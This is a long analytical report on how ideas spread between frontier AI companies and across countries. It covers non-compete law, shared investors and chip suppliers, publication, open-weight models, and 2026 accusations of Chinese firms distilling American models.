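British governments have considered reforming non-compete law but haven't settled on an approach. In 2023 the Conservatives proposed a three-month cap, half of DeepMind's shortest reported term, but didn't legislate. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper with several options, including a cap and a complete ban, and invited responses until February 2026.

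China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes of up to two years for managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer has to pay monthly compensation during the ban. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, courts generally award 30% of the employee's previous average wage.

| Place | Non-competes for a well-paid AI researcher | Length | Pay during the ban |
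|---|---|---|---|
| California | Void | None | None |
| Washington State | Enforceable if reasonable, until 30 June 2027 | Courts presume that more than 18 months is too long | Required only after a layoff |
| Britain | Enforceable if reasonable | Six to twelve months at DeepMind, reportedly | Normal salary at DeepMind |
| China | Enforceable | Up to two years | Required |

China's experience suggests that leads between domestic companies can be short without California's ban on non-competes. If non-compete law determined how long leads last, Chinese companies would have longer leads over one another than American ones do, because they can hold on to researchers for longer. But Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have all had the best Chinese model at some point since 2024. The comparison isn't clean, because most of these companies release open-weight models, which rivals can learn from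 without hiring anyone.

### How much of the domestic lag the law explains

Non-competes slow the spread of ideas by discouraging some people from leaving and delaying those who leave anyway. The first effect looks small. By the earlier estimate, if 50 people at DeepMind know an idea, one of them will join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI after 3.2 months on average. If departures fell by 8%, as in Michigan, the wait would be 3.5 months. If they fell by a quarter, roughly the gap between computer workers in Silicon Valley and the average computer worker in the job-hopping study, it would be 4.3 months.

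Delay matters far more. If everyone who left had to wait a year before joining a rival, the idea would take 15.2 months to arrive. Meta's new researchers would have started work in the summer of 2026, and after the same nine months of rebuilding, Muse Spark would have come out in spring 2027. California's rule may have saved Meta up to a year, if the hires were as important as they seem.

California's ban on non-competes can't have directly ended recent leads in the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, because those leads were too short for new hires to close. The ban may still help keep leads short, since years of free movement have left both companies with much the same knowledge. With twelve-month non-competes, ideas that spread only when employees change companies would reach rivals up to a year later, and leads based on those ideas could last that much longer. Ideas that a rival can work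 out from a paper or a product would spread as quickly as they do now.

These estimates are hard to check within the United States because the leading companies all operate under the same rule. Their offices elsewhere offer only a partial comparison. DeepMind has lost many researchers to rivals despite its non-competes, but it also employs people in California, and public counts don't separate those who had to wait out a non-compete from those who didn't. The law also doesn't give researchers a reason to leave. According to Axios, they move for money, computing power and the freedom to pursue their own approach, so a company that offers none of these will gain little from section 16600.

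California's ban on non-compete agreements lets an engineer in San Francisco join a Chinese company's local office as readily as Anthropic's, so it does not favour American employers over foreign ones. If such engineers mostly choose American companies, something other than non-compete law must explain why.

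## Shared investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each also sells computing power or chips to both. These ties help keep company leads short, mostly by giving companies that fall behind the money and hardware to catch up. Some contracts also let an investor see an AI company's confidential methods, but there is no well-documented public case of a secret passing from one frontier company to another through a shared investor or supplier.

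### Who invests in and supplies whom

The table shows the largest publicly known ties in late 2026. "Cloud" means that a company rents out computers in its data centres, as Microsoft does through its Azure service. xAI has belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Investor, cloud | Investor, cloud | Offers its models on Azure | Offers its models on Azure |
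| Amazon | Investor, cloud, chips | Investor, cloud, chips | — | Cloud |
| Google | Cloud | Investor, cloud, chips | Bought SpaceX shares in 2015 | Cloud |
| Nvidia | Investor, chips | Investor, chips | Investor, chips | Chips |
| Large funds | Altimeter, Coatue, Dragoneer, Sequoia | Altimeter, Coatue, Dragoneer, Sequoia | Sequoia | Vanguard, BlackRock |

Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after it went public in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google's share includes about $10 billion of stock that it bought alongside the public offering. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) reports that seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought $26 billion of stock in this way. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it and Nvidia $30 billion.

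Rivals also supply each other directly. Anthropic rents Colossus, the computing complex that xAI built in Memphis, in a deal worth up to $45 billion that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Any table of these ties is probably incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides had named only four of them. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

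### What an investor can see

The best evidence on what these contracts allow comes from the Federal Trade Commission. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the results, but it omits most details that would identify a company and covers documents only up to September 2024.

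More than one partnership gave the cloud provider access to some of its partner's core technology, which can include models, training methods and source code. One partnership's early plans included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights". At least one cloud provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. At least one partnership also let the companies exchange employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other company. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. Such exchanges can spread tacit knowledge without anyone changing jobs.

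Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work are unusually broad. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could continue the work by itself if OpenAI disappeared. An October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Yet Microsoft hasn't built one of the world's strongest models, and neither has Amazon, despite its partnership with Anthropic.

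Access may still have been useful, since some of these investors had reasons not to duplicate their partners' work. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. Executives at one cloud provider in the FTC study agreed that paying for the same research twice made no sense. Still, if seeing a rival's methods were enough to match its models, at least one of these investors would probably have done so by now.

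A Microsoft employee who learned one of OpenAI's secrets and deliberately passed it to Anthropic would probably break Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, and perhaps trade-secret law. A careless leak is easier to imagine. An engineer who has watched OpenAI's training runs fail on Azure might help Anthropic avoid the same fault without thinking of this as revealing a secret.

Companies can reduce this risk by separating the staff who handle one partner's information from those who handle another's, but it is hard to tell how well they do this. One cloud provider has publicly said that separate teams handle its investments and its cloud contracts, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. The FTC's summary of the study left open how cloud providers share information among their investment, cloud and AI research teams.

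### Board seats and investors who back rivals

Directors can see a company's plans long before the public does. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. In 2022, while an OpenAI director, he co-founded a competing AI company, Inflection. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up the seat in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Microsoft still expected to receive information from OpenAI and meet with it regularly.

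Anthropic's largest corporate investors have less formal influence. Allocations reports that court documents from early 2025 showed Google had no voting control, board seat or board observer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic business partners mostly hold a class of shares that generally carries no votes. These limits restrict control more than access to information, because a supplier without votes can still learn a great deal through its contracts.

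Venture capital firms used to try harder to avoid backing competitors. In 2020 Sequoia gave up a $21 million investment in the payments company Finix because Finix competed with Stripe, which Sequoia also backed. By 2026 Sequoia had invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It co-led Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May with Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

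OpenAI tried to discourage such overlaps. In October 2024 Reuters reported that it had asked investors not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later denied that there was a general ban, but said that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor.

A fund that owns shares in both companies may therefore know little about how either trains its models. Many shareholders never had access to that information anyway. In June 2026, the British investment trust Baillie Gifford US Growth had 7.5% of its assets in Anthropic, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. That stake ties the trust's returns to Anthropic's value, but it doesn't give the trust's managers access to Anthropic's training methods.

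### What a shared investor wants

An investor that owns shares in two competitors cares about their combined value, so it may welcome or resist the spread of ideas between them. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two AI companies, and the leader has a secret method. If the method spreads, the follower gains $4 billion and the leader loses $3 billion, so the fund gains $100 million. But if sharing the method sets off a price war that raises the leader's loss to $6 billion, the fund loses $200 million, so it might prefer not to pass the secret on even if it could.

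Studies of venture capital have found both patterns. Juanita González-Uribe's *Exchanges of Innovation Resources Inside Venture Capital Portfolios* (2020) found that after a company joined an investor's portfolio, its exchanges with other companies in the portfolio, such as patent citations, rose by about 60% on average compared with similar companies outside it. Two startups rarely have much to do with each other, so this increase may amount to only a few extra exchanges. It also includes open cooperation, which investors often encourage and which isn't a leak.

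*Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) examined drug startups whose investors also owned a competitor. These investors tended to hold back projects and withhold funding at the startup that was behind. This saves money on duplicated research but makes it harder for that startup to catch up. If AI investors behaved this way, shared ownership would help leading companies stay ahead for longer.

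A shared investor can also hurt the companies whose information it holds. Pahnke, McDonald, Wang and colleagues, in *Exposed* (2015), studied 22 years of investment in startups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery. Startups innovated less when they shared an investor with a competitor, and the effect depended on how much opportunity and motive the investor had to leak information. This pattern fits leaks through investors, but the researchers didn't observe any leaks.

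These results may not carry over well to frontier AI. A venture capitalist often sits on a small startup's board and helps choose its projects, but a fund that owns 1% of OpenAI can't tell it which model to cancel. The largest AI investors also sell chips and computing power, so they make money from the spending of both the leader and the follower. That gives them less reason than drug investors have to cut off a follower's funding.

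### Money for followers

Shared investors have shortened company leads most clearly through funding. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. It could afford this only with outside money, including more than $10 billion that Amazon and Google together had invested or promised by late 2024. In the first half of 2026, the same costs were down to 55% of Anthropic's revenue, which had grown to $16.3 billion.

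Some of these investments are less risky than they look because much of the money returns to the investor. A cloud provider invests in an AI company, which agrees to spend a large part of the investment on renting the provider's computers. The FTC calls this circular spending. If the AI company fails, the provider can rent the computers to someone else, and one provider in the study expected to recover the cost of its equipment even then. The lower risk lets cloud providers support a follower that a cautious bank might refuse.

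The chip company Broadcom has gone further by lending Anthropic money to pay what it owes Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic can cover its quarterly fees for leased equipment by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes can total $42 billion and normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

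An investor's money can shorten a lead considerably even if the investor teaches the follower nothing. In the earlier domestic example from Gan's model, the follower found 4 ideas a month by itself and stayed 10 ideas, or one month, behind the leader. If new funding lets the follower find 7 ideas a month, the gap falls to 5 ideas, or about two weeks.

Investors can also widen a lead by backing whoever is ahead, and OpenAI has received far more money than most of its rivals. But Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now fund both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither can count on their money to get ahead of the other. A large company may also back a second AI developer to avoid depending on just one. Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, when it already owned more than a quarter of OpenAI.

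### How suppliers spread improvements

When Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024, it named Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the organisations it expected to use them. Blackwell alone could not give any of these companies a long lead, because their rivals were getting the same chips. Early deliveries might put one company ahead by weeks or months, but Nvidia has little reason to make that lead permanent, since a single dominant customer could demand lower prices.

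Customers can use Google's and Amazon's own AI chips only through the company that designed them or its cloud service. Google has trained its own models on its chips, called TPUs, for years. It also rents them to Anthropic, which trains and runs models on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. A company that sells access to its chips gives up some of the advantage of having designed them.

Suppliers also learn what their customers will need, because customers have to explain which calculations are slow, how much memory their models use and how fast data must travel between chips. One cloud provider in the FTC study described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Such requests can reveal something about a secret model. If a customer suddenly wants chips to exchange many small packets of data, its next model may divide its work among many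 specialised parts. The supplier's engineers would find it much harder to work out what data the customer uses or how it grades tasks.

Other customers can then benefit from these lessons when they use the next generation of chips. Anthropic has worked closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, enough to fill several very large data centres. OpenAI may therefore benefit from changes that Amazon made on Anthropic's advice, even if it never learns what the advice was. Anthropic knew from the start that Amazon sells its chips to others.

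Broadcom has even more of these connections. It helps Google design TPUs, works with OpenAI on OpenAI's own chip, and lends to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, joined Meta's board in 2024. Broadcom is therefore well placed to see what several frontier companies want. Its customers presumably know this and limit what they tell it, but it can't help design their chips without knowing quite a lot.

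### From a new chip to everyone's software

Chips also need software that uses them efficiently, and improvements to this software can spread faster than the chips do. FlashAttention is a well-documented example. It speeds up attention, the part of a transformer that compares each fragment of a text with the others. For a text of 8,192 fragments, a simple program fills a table with about 67 million comparisons. The table is far too large for the small, fast memory next to the chip's calculating units, so the chip repeatedly writes parts of it to slower memory and reads them back.

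In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, published a way to avoid this. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. The result is the same apart from small rounding differences, but the chip spends much less time moving data.

Each new chip can require new code. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, was better than earlier chips at moving data while it calculated. FlashAttention-2, published in July 2023, made little use of this and reached only about 35% of the H100's maximum speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raised this to up to 75% by overlapping data movement with calculation. The team included people from Nvidia, Meta, universities and smaller companies.

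Suppose attention takes up 30% of a 100-day training run. Doubling its speed would shorten the run by 15 days. A company that kept the code to itself could gain that much on its rivals with every such run. But this code was free to download, so everyone with the right chips could save the same amount of time.

Most researchers could get FlashAttention-2's faster code just by updating PyTorch, a free software library that began at Meta and that AI developers use very widely. PyTorch added FlashAttention-2 in January 2024, about six months after its publication. OpenAI also gave rivals a useful tool in 2021 when it released Triton, which makes it easier to write fast code for AI chips.

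FlashAttention shows how quickly an improvement can reach everyone, but it was public from the beginning, so it isn't evidence that suppliers spread secrets. Frontier companies also write private code for their chips and have no obligation to put it in a shared library. If OpenAI made attention 10% faster than the public version, it could keep that code private, and Anthropic wouldn't learn the method by updating PyTorch.

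Evidence of an actual leak would need to show that one company used a secret method, that people at a supplier or investor knew about it, and that a rival adopted it because of them. The FTC's documents support the first two parts in some partnerships, since cloud providers saw confidential methods, but they don't show a rival AI developer receiving those methods. The FTC's study wasn't designed to look for leaks, and it ended before Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

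### Contracts that leave other companies out

The same contracts that keep OpenAI and Anthropic close together may leave other American companies further behind. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing power. OpenAI has $730.4 billion and Anthropic $671.5 billion, followed by Microsoft with $70.9 billion and Meta with $65.2 billion. The totals count contracts at their full stated value, including upper limits that a company may never reach, and leave out the data centres that companies build for themselves. They are therefore a poor guide to the computing power of Google, which makes its own chips.

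Many of these agreements last for years. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion even if it doesn't use all the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver. The suppliers can't easily promise the same capacity to a startup. In 2023 one cloud provider in the FTC study wrote that it was already turning away a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. How much this matters depends on how far computing power determines capability.

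Long contracts can hurt the favoured company too. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to move to Azure and, judging by its public code, was still moving 17 months later. Software written for one company's chips often needs rewriting for another's, so an AI company that commits to a supplier whose next chip is late or slow could fall behind its rivals. Anthropic reduces this risk by using several kinds of chips, but it has to maintain software for each.

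### Which ties cross borders

Shared software crosses borders most easily. In February 2025 DeepSeek released attention code for Nvidia's H100 generation of chips and credited FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 as inspirations. An improvement to a free library becomes available to domestic and foreign developers at the same time, provided they have suitable chips. Chips cross borders less freely because the United States limits what Nvidia can sell to China.

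AI investment crosses many borders but mostly excludes China. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix invested three months later. Microsoft and Nvidia have both backed the French AI company Mistral, so France has some access to the same investors. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models above a certain size.

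Chinese AI companies have a similar network. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot and Z.ai, although both investors also build competing models. Chinese companies can therefore get money and computing power from shared backers, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Sharing backers may help explain why several of them have had the best Chinese model at different times, but it gives them no direct view of what American companies are doing.

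## Publication, open models and imitation

Chinese companies can learn much about American AI without hiring anyone or sharing an investor. They can read papers, download open-weight models, notice what a new product can do, and train their own models on the text it produces. American rivals can do the same things, often on the same day. These routes shorten national leads as well as company leads, so they give no reason to expect a country to stay ahead longer than its companies do.

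### Papers

A good paper explains a method and reports that it worked. The reader still has to write the code, find suitable data and work out what the paper omits, such as which settings failed. Even so, a paper can help a rival a great deal. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published.

American companies have since become more secretive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that, starting with GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights (the trained parameters) and training procedures secret. The change was gradual, since OpenAI still published a long paper on GPT-3, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training data. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) explains that a company whose advantage lies in its training know-how, infrastructure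 and choice of data will want to guard all of these as trade secrets.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules later. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that stricter vetting had made it harder to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted in Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). Six months is about as long as the American lead over China, and twice as long as a company typically stays in first place.

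Counts of papers show a smaller change. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then declined by 14%, which would leave it at 9 or 10%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a clearer fall since 2018–2021 in the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences, and suggested that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic research. A company can withhold the papers its rivals would most like to read without publishing fewer papers overall.

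### Two methods from DeepSeek

Most Chinese AI companies publish their models' code and weights, according to Luong, and some also explain their methods in detail. DeepSeek has published two methods that other developers have widely adopted, multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

MLA, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, saves memory when a model runs. As a transformer generates text, it compares each new fragment with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier fragment in each layer. In a long conversation, these can fill a chip's memory. MLA instead stores a short compressed version, from which the model can recover them. In DeepSeek's V3 model, the full keys and values would be 32,768 numbers per fragment in each layer. MLA stores 576, about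 57 times fewer, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

GRPO, from a DeepSeek paper of February 2024 on mathematical reasoning, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In this stage of training a model learns from its scores on tasks, but a score means little without knowing what score to expect, since a mediocre answer to a very hard question may be the best the model has managed. The usual method before GRPO trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the score. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

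advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, and 4 answers are correct and score 1 while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. A company that adopts DeepSeek's formula, GRPO, therefore still needs a large supply of tasks at the right level of difficulty and a reliable way to grade them.

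American companies could use both methods as soon as DeepSeek published them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses them, because those companies keep their methods secret.

### Open-weight models

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run, study and adapt it without paying for the original training. It usually doesn't get the training data or a record of failed experiments. It can match the downloaded model in an afternoon, but it needs its own training recipe to build a much better one.

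Open model files spread easily. Luong reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller reasoning models, which it had made by further training Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, a domestic rival, and Llama models from Meta, an American company.

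Open-weight models help followers more than leaders. A start-up with no model of its own can save years of work by downloading one, while OpenAI gains little from a model less capable than its own, unless the model contains a new idea.

This may be why companies often keep their best models closed. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. That was in line with its earlier practice, as Epoch AI notes that since mid-2024 Alibaba has released most of its models openly but kept the best ones closed. Baidu, by contrast, opened ERNIE 4.5 after R1, citing DeepSeek as a reason, though Epoch AI wasn't sure whether ERNIE 5.0 was also open. Chinese companies still release the strongest open-weight models, so at most some of them are moving away from open releases.

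American companies haven't been consistent about openness either. Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation of models closed at first and release open versions eventually. OpenAI and Google release some open-weight models but keep their strongest ones closed.

### Knowing that it can be done

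A product can help rivals even if its maker explains nothing, because it proves that such a product can be built. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would earn $200 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance expects to earn $20 million, so it won't start. If a rival then releases a working product, the company might raise its estimate to 60%. It now expects to earn $120 million, so the project is worth funding. The company still has to find a method, which may differ from the rival's. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after the first runner did.

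The protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 is an early example. DeepMind showed its results at a competition in late 2020 but described the design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, with perhaps half the computation. The team published it on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%.

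Reasoning models spread in much the same way. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and hid most of the model's written reasoning from users, but several companies released their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI had used for o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Epoch AI had also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, Anthropic already had the idea and spent most of the five months it took to pass o1-mini on training, testing and preparing a product.

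DeepSeek passed o1-mini five weeks before Anthropic did. This is easier to understand if the main clue was in OpenAI's public announcement, which DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Anthropic in San Francisco could read at the same time.

The most disputed case of 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on one index 37 days after Fable 5's release. Nobody could work out how Anthropic had made Fable 5 and train a rival from scratch in that time, so Moonshot must already have been working along similar lines. American officials alleged that it had also used Claude's answers.

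### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. In its original form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next fragment of text. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 95% and Sydney 4%, and the student is trained to match both numbers. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open-weight model. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word "Canberra", so the student learns less from each example.

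The follower gets good answers to its questions without having to work out how to train a model that could write them. It still needs a capable model to start from, and it has to choose the questions and filter out bad answers.

DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models are a useful test because DeepSeek published the results. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's written reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the examples contain roughly 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and on GPQA, the test of PhD-level reasoning. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

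| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. The smallest model does fairly well on MATH but barely beats the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA. A follower that looked only at MATH could conclude that distillation had given it nearly all of R1's ability.

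The estimated savings vary just as much. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining computation needed to reach a given score several times over on GPQA, and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. Because these results differ so much, Epoch AI is wary of relying on single tests. The broader evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but its developers had also made other improvements. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse when they need to recall facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times.

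Distillation has other limits. A follower can't distil a model it can't use, such as the unreleased Mythos Preview. Models also seem to need a lot of their own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so a follower still has to build a reinforcement learning system.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude in this way, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each. The amounts of text in the table are rough estimates based on Nathan Lambert's suggested average of 10,000 tokens per exchange.

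| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate text | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion tokens | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion tokens | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion tokens | Coding agents, use of software tools |

By this estimate, DeepSeek collected less than half as much text from Claude as it had used to train its small reasoning models, so Claude's answers probably explain little of its progress. MiniMax collected more than thirty times as much as DeepSeek's small models needed, and Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. But the amount of text evidently doesn't determine which company does best, since Moonshot collected about a quarter as many exchanges as MiniMax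 and released the stronger model that July.

Anthropic's account suggests that distillation is more useful than one would conclude from the small Qwen models. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and companies also used Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning. GRPO supplies neither good tasks nor reliable grading. Distillation can also start soon after a release. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

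Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. In the same post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for such limits. It attributed the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", but it published totals and descriptions rather than records that outsiders could check.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign to extract capabilities from its models, in a letter covered by AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models for Kimi K3. In September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai and claimed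 that Chinese developers had been distilling American models since at least late 2024. None of the four companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Later that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the charge about Kimi K3 by joking that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, counting from 1 July, when he said Fable 5 had gone public. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reported that several AI experts thought the accusation lacked evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's reply is good evidence that Moonshot didn't build Kimi K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers. Moonshot could still have trained on them at a late stage, or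 used older Claude models.

China's Ministry of Commerce also stressed the short interval. It called the accusations baseless and said they reflected a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times. The ministry gave no examples of American distillation. Epoch AI had heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but didn't know how seriously to take them.

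Some of the best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai after American companies made distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed the date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only one model, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame someone else. But if the source is right, Z.ai had been relying on American models' answers to finish GLM-5.5.

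### The effect on national leads

A way of learning that is equally open to all followers shortens the national lead more than the company lead, because foreign followers have fewer other ways to learn. In the earlier example from Gan's model, diffusion closes 60% of the gap with domestic rivals (the company lead) each month and 10% of the gap with foreign ones (the national lead). Suppose distillation lets every follower close another 10% of the gap each month. The company lead falls from 30 days to 26, while the national lead falls from six months to three. The national lead is then three and a half times as long as the company lead, down from six times.

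Secrecy can slow foreign rivals more than domestic ones. If DeepMind holds back a paper for six months, DeepSeek has to wait for it or work out the method independently, while OpenAI might hire someone who already knows it. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers the day they appear, so a Chinese company that publishes its methods would struggle to keep any lead it gained over them.

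## How national borders slow the spread of knowledge

Papers and open models are available in Hangzhou as soon as they are in San Francisco. Other knowledge spreads only when people meet, change jobs or steal files, and a border can hinder all of these. Patent studies suggest that borders slow the spread of ideas even after allowing for distance, but not by enough to explain why the American lead is three to six times as long as the leading company's. The movement of researchers probably explains more. Some of the advantage may also belong to the San Francisco area rather than to the United States.

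### Borders and distance

Vancouver is much closer to San Francisco than New York is. If only distance slowed ideas, a method from San Francisco should reach Vancouver before New York. If the border slows them too, New York might get it first. Economists have tried to separate the two effects using patent citations, since patents list their inventors' home towns.

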